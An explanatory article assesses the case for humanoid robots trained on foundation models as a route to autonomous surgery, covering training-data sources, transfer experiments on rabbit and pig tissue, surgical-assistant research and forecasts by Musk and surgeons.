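Yip made the case for combining the two in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. It rests on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. In UC San Diego's summary, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

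1. A model needs a very large amount of data to learn surgery. Collecting it with today's surgical robots and surgeons would take too much work and money, and medical recordings raise privacy problems.
2. Industrial humanoids are improving quickly because companies are training foundation models for them.
3. A surgical robot with arms and multi-fingered hands could use those models.
4. Humanoids are therefore a promising route to autonomous surgery, though not in the near future.

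The first premise is only partly right, because useful data already exist in huge quantities. Surgeons do more than 3 million da Vinci procedures a year, and Yee and colleagues point out that a teleoperated robot records the instruments' motion as a by-product. Hospitals, patients and Intuitive control access to these recordings. If they agreed to share them, a da Vinci would be a much better source of data than a humanoid that has operated on two pigs.

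Surgeons working by hand are another source of training data. In a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, about three in four minimally invasive abdominal operations used hand-held instruments rather than a robot. The rabbit study showed that sensors on such instruments can collect enough data to train a policy. These data could help a humanoid, which holds similar tools, but they would help any other robot arm just as much.

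Keyhole surgery weakens the third premise, whether the model controls the robot's hand or only the instrument tip. A factory model learns that moving a hand left moves the tool left, but a surgical instrument pivots at the port, so its tip moves the opposite way. If the model controls the humanoid's hand directly, it has to unlearn some of its factory skills. If it controls only the instrument tip and other software works out the arm movements, as in San Diego, the hand's shape no longer matters, and the same model could run a da Vinci robot or an industrial arm.

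The argument is stronger for tasks outside the body, such as picking up a tool and handing it to someone. This task is much the same in a factory and an operating room, and human-like hands are useful in both.

### Whether factory skills transfer to living tissue

Yee and colleagues provide some direct evidence on transfer. One model they tried was GR00T-H, a medical version of the models NVIDIA built for humanoid robots. They trained it further on their own recordings from dead rabbits and tested it in the simulator. The task was to lift the appendix, reach the cutting site and close the jaws on the tissue without pushing too hard against the port. GR00T-H failed all 16 attempts, while the team's much smaller policy succeeded in 81% of its attempts.

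This comparison counts against the strongest version of Yip's argument, but it is only one comparison, and the team that ran it had carefully tuned its own design. GR00T-H also did not receive the surgical phase as input, while the best policy did. A newer or better-adapted model might do much better.

General visual training did transfer, and it seems to transfer more easily than training on actions. The team replaced a standard image-processing network with DINOv3, a model trained on a very large collection of general images. Excessive movement at the port fell from 88% of simulated runs to 6%, and successful lifts rose from 12% to 69%. A model trained on surgical images gave no further benefit.

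Even moving from dead to live tissue was difficult. Training the policy on dead rabbits first reduced its prediction error by 14% when the team used only a quarter of its recordings of live tissue, but made almost no difference when the team used all of them. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Their result is also partly consistent with Yip's view, since training on related work helped when surgical data were scarce.

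Prediction error is a poor guide to safety, however, so developers have to test a policy by letting it act. As the team retrained more of the vision model, the policy copied the recorded movements more closely, but the share of simulated runs with dangerous movement at the port rose from 6% to 69%.

Living tissue also limits which mistakes a robot can learn to recover from. SRT-H could try again after a missed grasp, just as a factory robot can pick up a part it dropped, but no recovery skill it learned would undo a cut through the main bile duct.

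### How much data teleoperated operations would provide

A surgeon who operates through a humanoid produces the kind of recording that imitation learning needs. The two pig operations included about 84 minutes of control through the robot, compared with the 135 minutes that trained the rabbit policy. The pig operations would probably be less useful for training than their length suggests, because they covered a long procedure only twice, while the rabbit recordings covered the same short sequence 849 times.

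Ordinary operations repeat each step too rarely to be a practical source of training demonstrations. Removing a gallbladder involves only about 17 of the Johns Hopkins tasks, so collecting 18,000 demonstrations would take more than 1,000 operations. The researchers collected them from 34 organs because they could repeat the tasks on dead tissue for hours. They could also make mistakes on purpose to record how to recover from them, which no surgeon could do on a patient.

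Rare anatomy makes the problem worse. If a dangerous variation occurs in 1 patient in 100, a team would need to record about 5,000 operations to get 50 examples. Teleoperated humanoids could collect that much data only if hospitals already used them widely. They would first have to prove worth using under a surgeon's control, and the evidence on cost and speed does not yet show that they can.

### An assistant before a surgeon

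The San Diego team's stated goal is more modest than building a robot surgeon. "One of our goals is to develop the autonomous surgical assistant," Yip said in UC San Diego's July 2026 announcement. A surgeon would be present to notice the assistant's mistakes, and errors in aiming a camera are usually easier to correct than errors in cutting.

Research on other robots suggests that this goal is realistic. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the surgeon's camera throughout soft-tissue operations on living subjects. It decided where to point the camera by recognising the stage of the operation, the surgeon's current action and the tissue in view. Users reported less workload than with a human assistant and got a better view. In the Johns Hopkins cadaver study, a person made the decisions and controlled a G1 robot, but the surgeon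 still preferred a human assistant.

CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) also presents its robot as a helper, one that interprets the camera picture and acts on it. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon stitches. It concludes that such help is a feasible target for robots. A humanoid's hands could be an advantage in this kind of job.

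To relieve staff shortages, a humanoid assistant would have to work without a human operator. It would also have to stay sterile, avoid pressing on tissue and move away when the surgeon needs space, and the G1 has had trouble with all three.

A hospital without a surgeon would need a robot that could interpret the anatomy, recognise when an operation is going wrong and open the abdomen in an emergency, so an autonomous assistant would not be enough. Mars missions would need the same abilities, because the communication delay rules out control from Earth. The gallbladder and appendix experiments tested none of these.

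### Forecasts of robot surgeons

Elon Musk expects much faster progress. In January 2026, he said on the *Moonshots* podcast that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would surpass the world's best surgeons within three years (Wei, 2026, *Will robots cut need for surgeons?*). In their paper on the pig operations, Liang and colleagues mention high-profile claims of "superhuman surgeries" but say it is still unclear how close humanoids are to meeting surgery's demands for precision, stability and safety.

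Doctors who use surgical robots have been more cautious. In Wei's March 2026 article, a doctor whose patient had robot-assisted prostate surgery said such operations "still cannot happen without doctors overseeing everything". Zhang Kai, a director of urology in Beijing, praised the robots as precise tools for surgeons. MicroPort's chief medical officer, Brian Chang, likewise described the AI behind the company's autonomous pig operation as a way to support surgeons.

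Lucas Zekai Liang, the pig study's first author, also told the media that it would take "considerable time" before humanoids could operate on patients, according to Newsgd. He listed precision, sterilisation, safety, regulatory approval and large-scale testing as unsolved problems. Better AI would help with precision and safety, but not with sterilisation, because the robot's arms do not fit in a steriliser.

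The plausibility of Musk's forecast depends on what he means by "surpass." The eye-injection robot is already more precise than surgeons at one task, and similar results are likely before 2029. Software is also improving quickly. Learned policies for multi-step surgery progressed from operating on dead gallbladders to operating on live rabbits in 14 months.

The claim that a robot surpasses the best surgeons at whole operations is much stronger, and proving it would take a long time even if the robot were ready. Experienced robotic surgeons report major bile duct injuries in 0.1% of gallbladder removals or fewer. A robot would have to complete about 3,000 removals in a row without such an injury to show a rate below 0.1% from operations alone. Human trials would have to start well before 2029 to include that many operations, and regulators would first want convincing results from far more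 animals than any of these teams has used.
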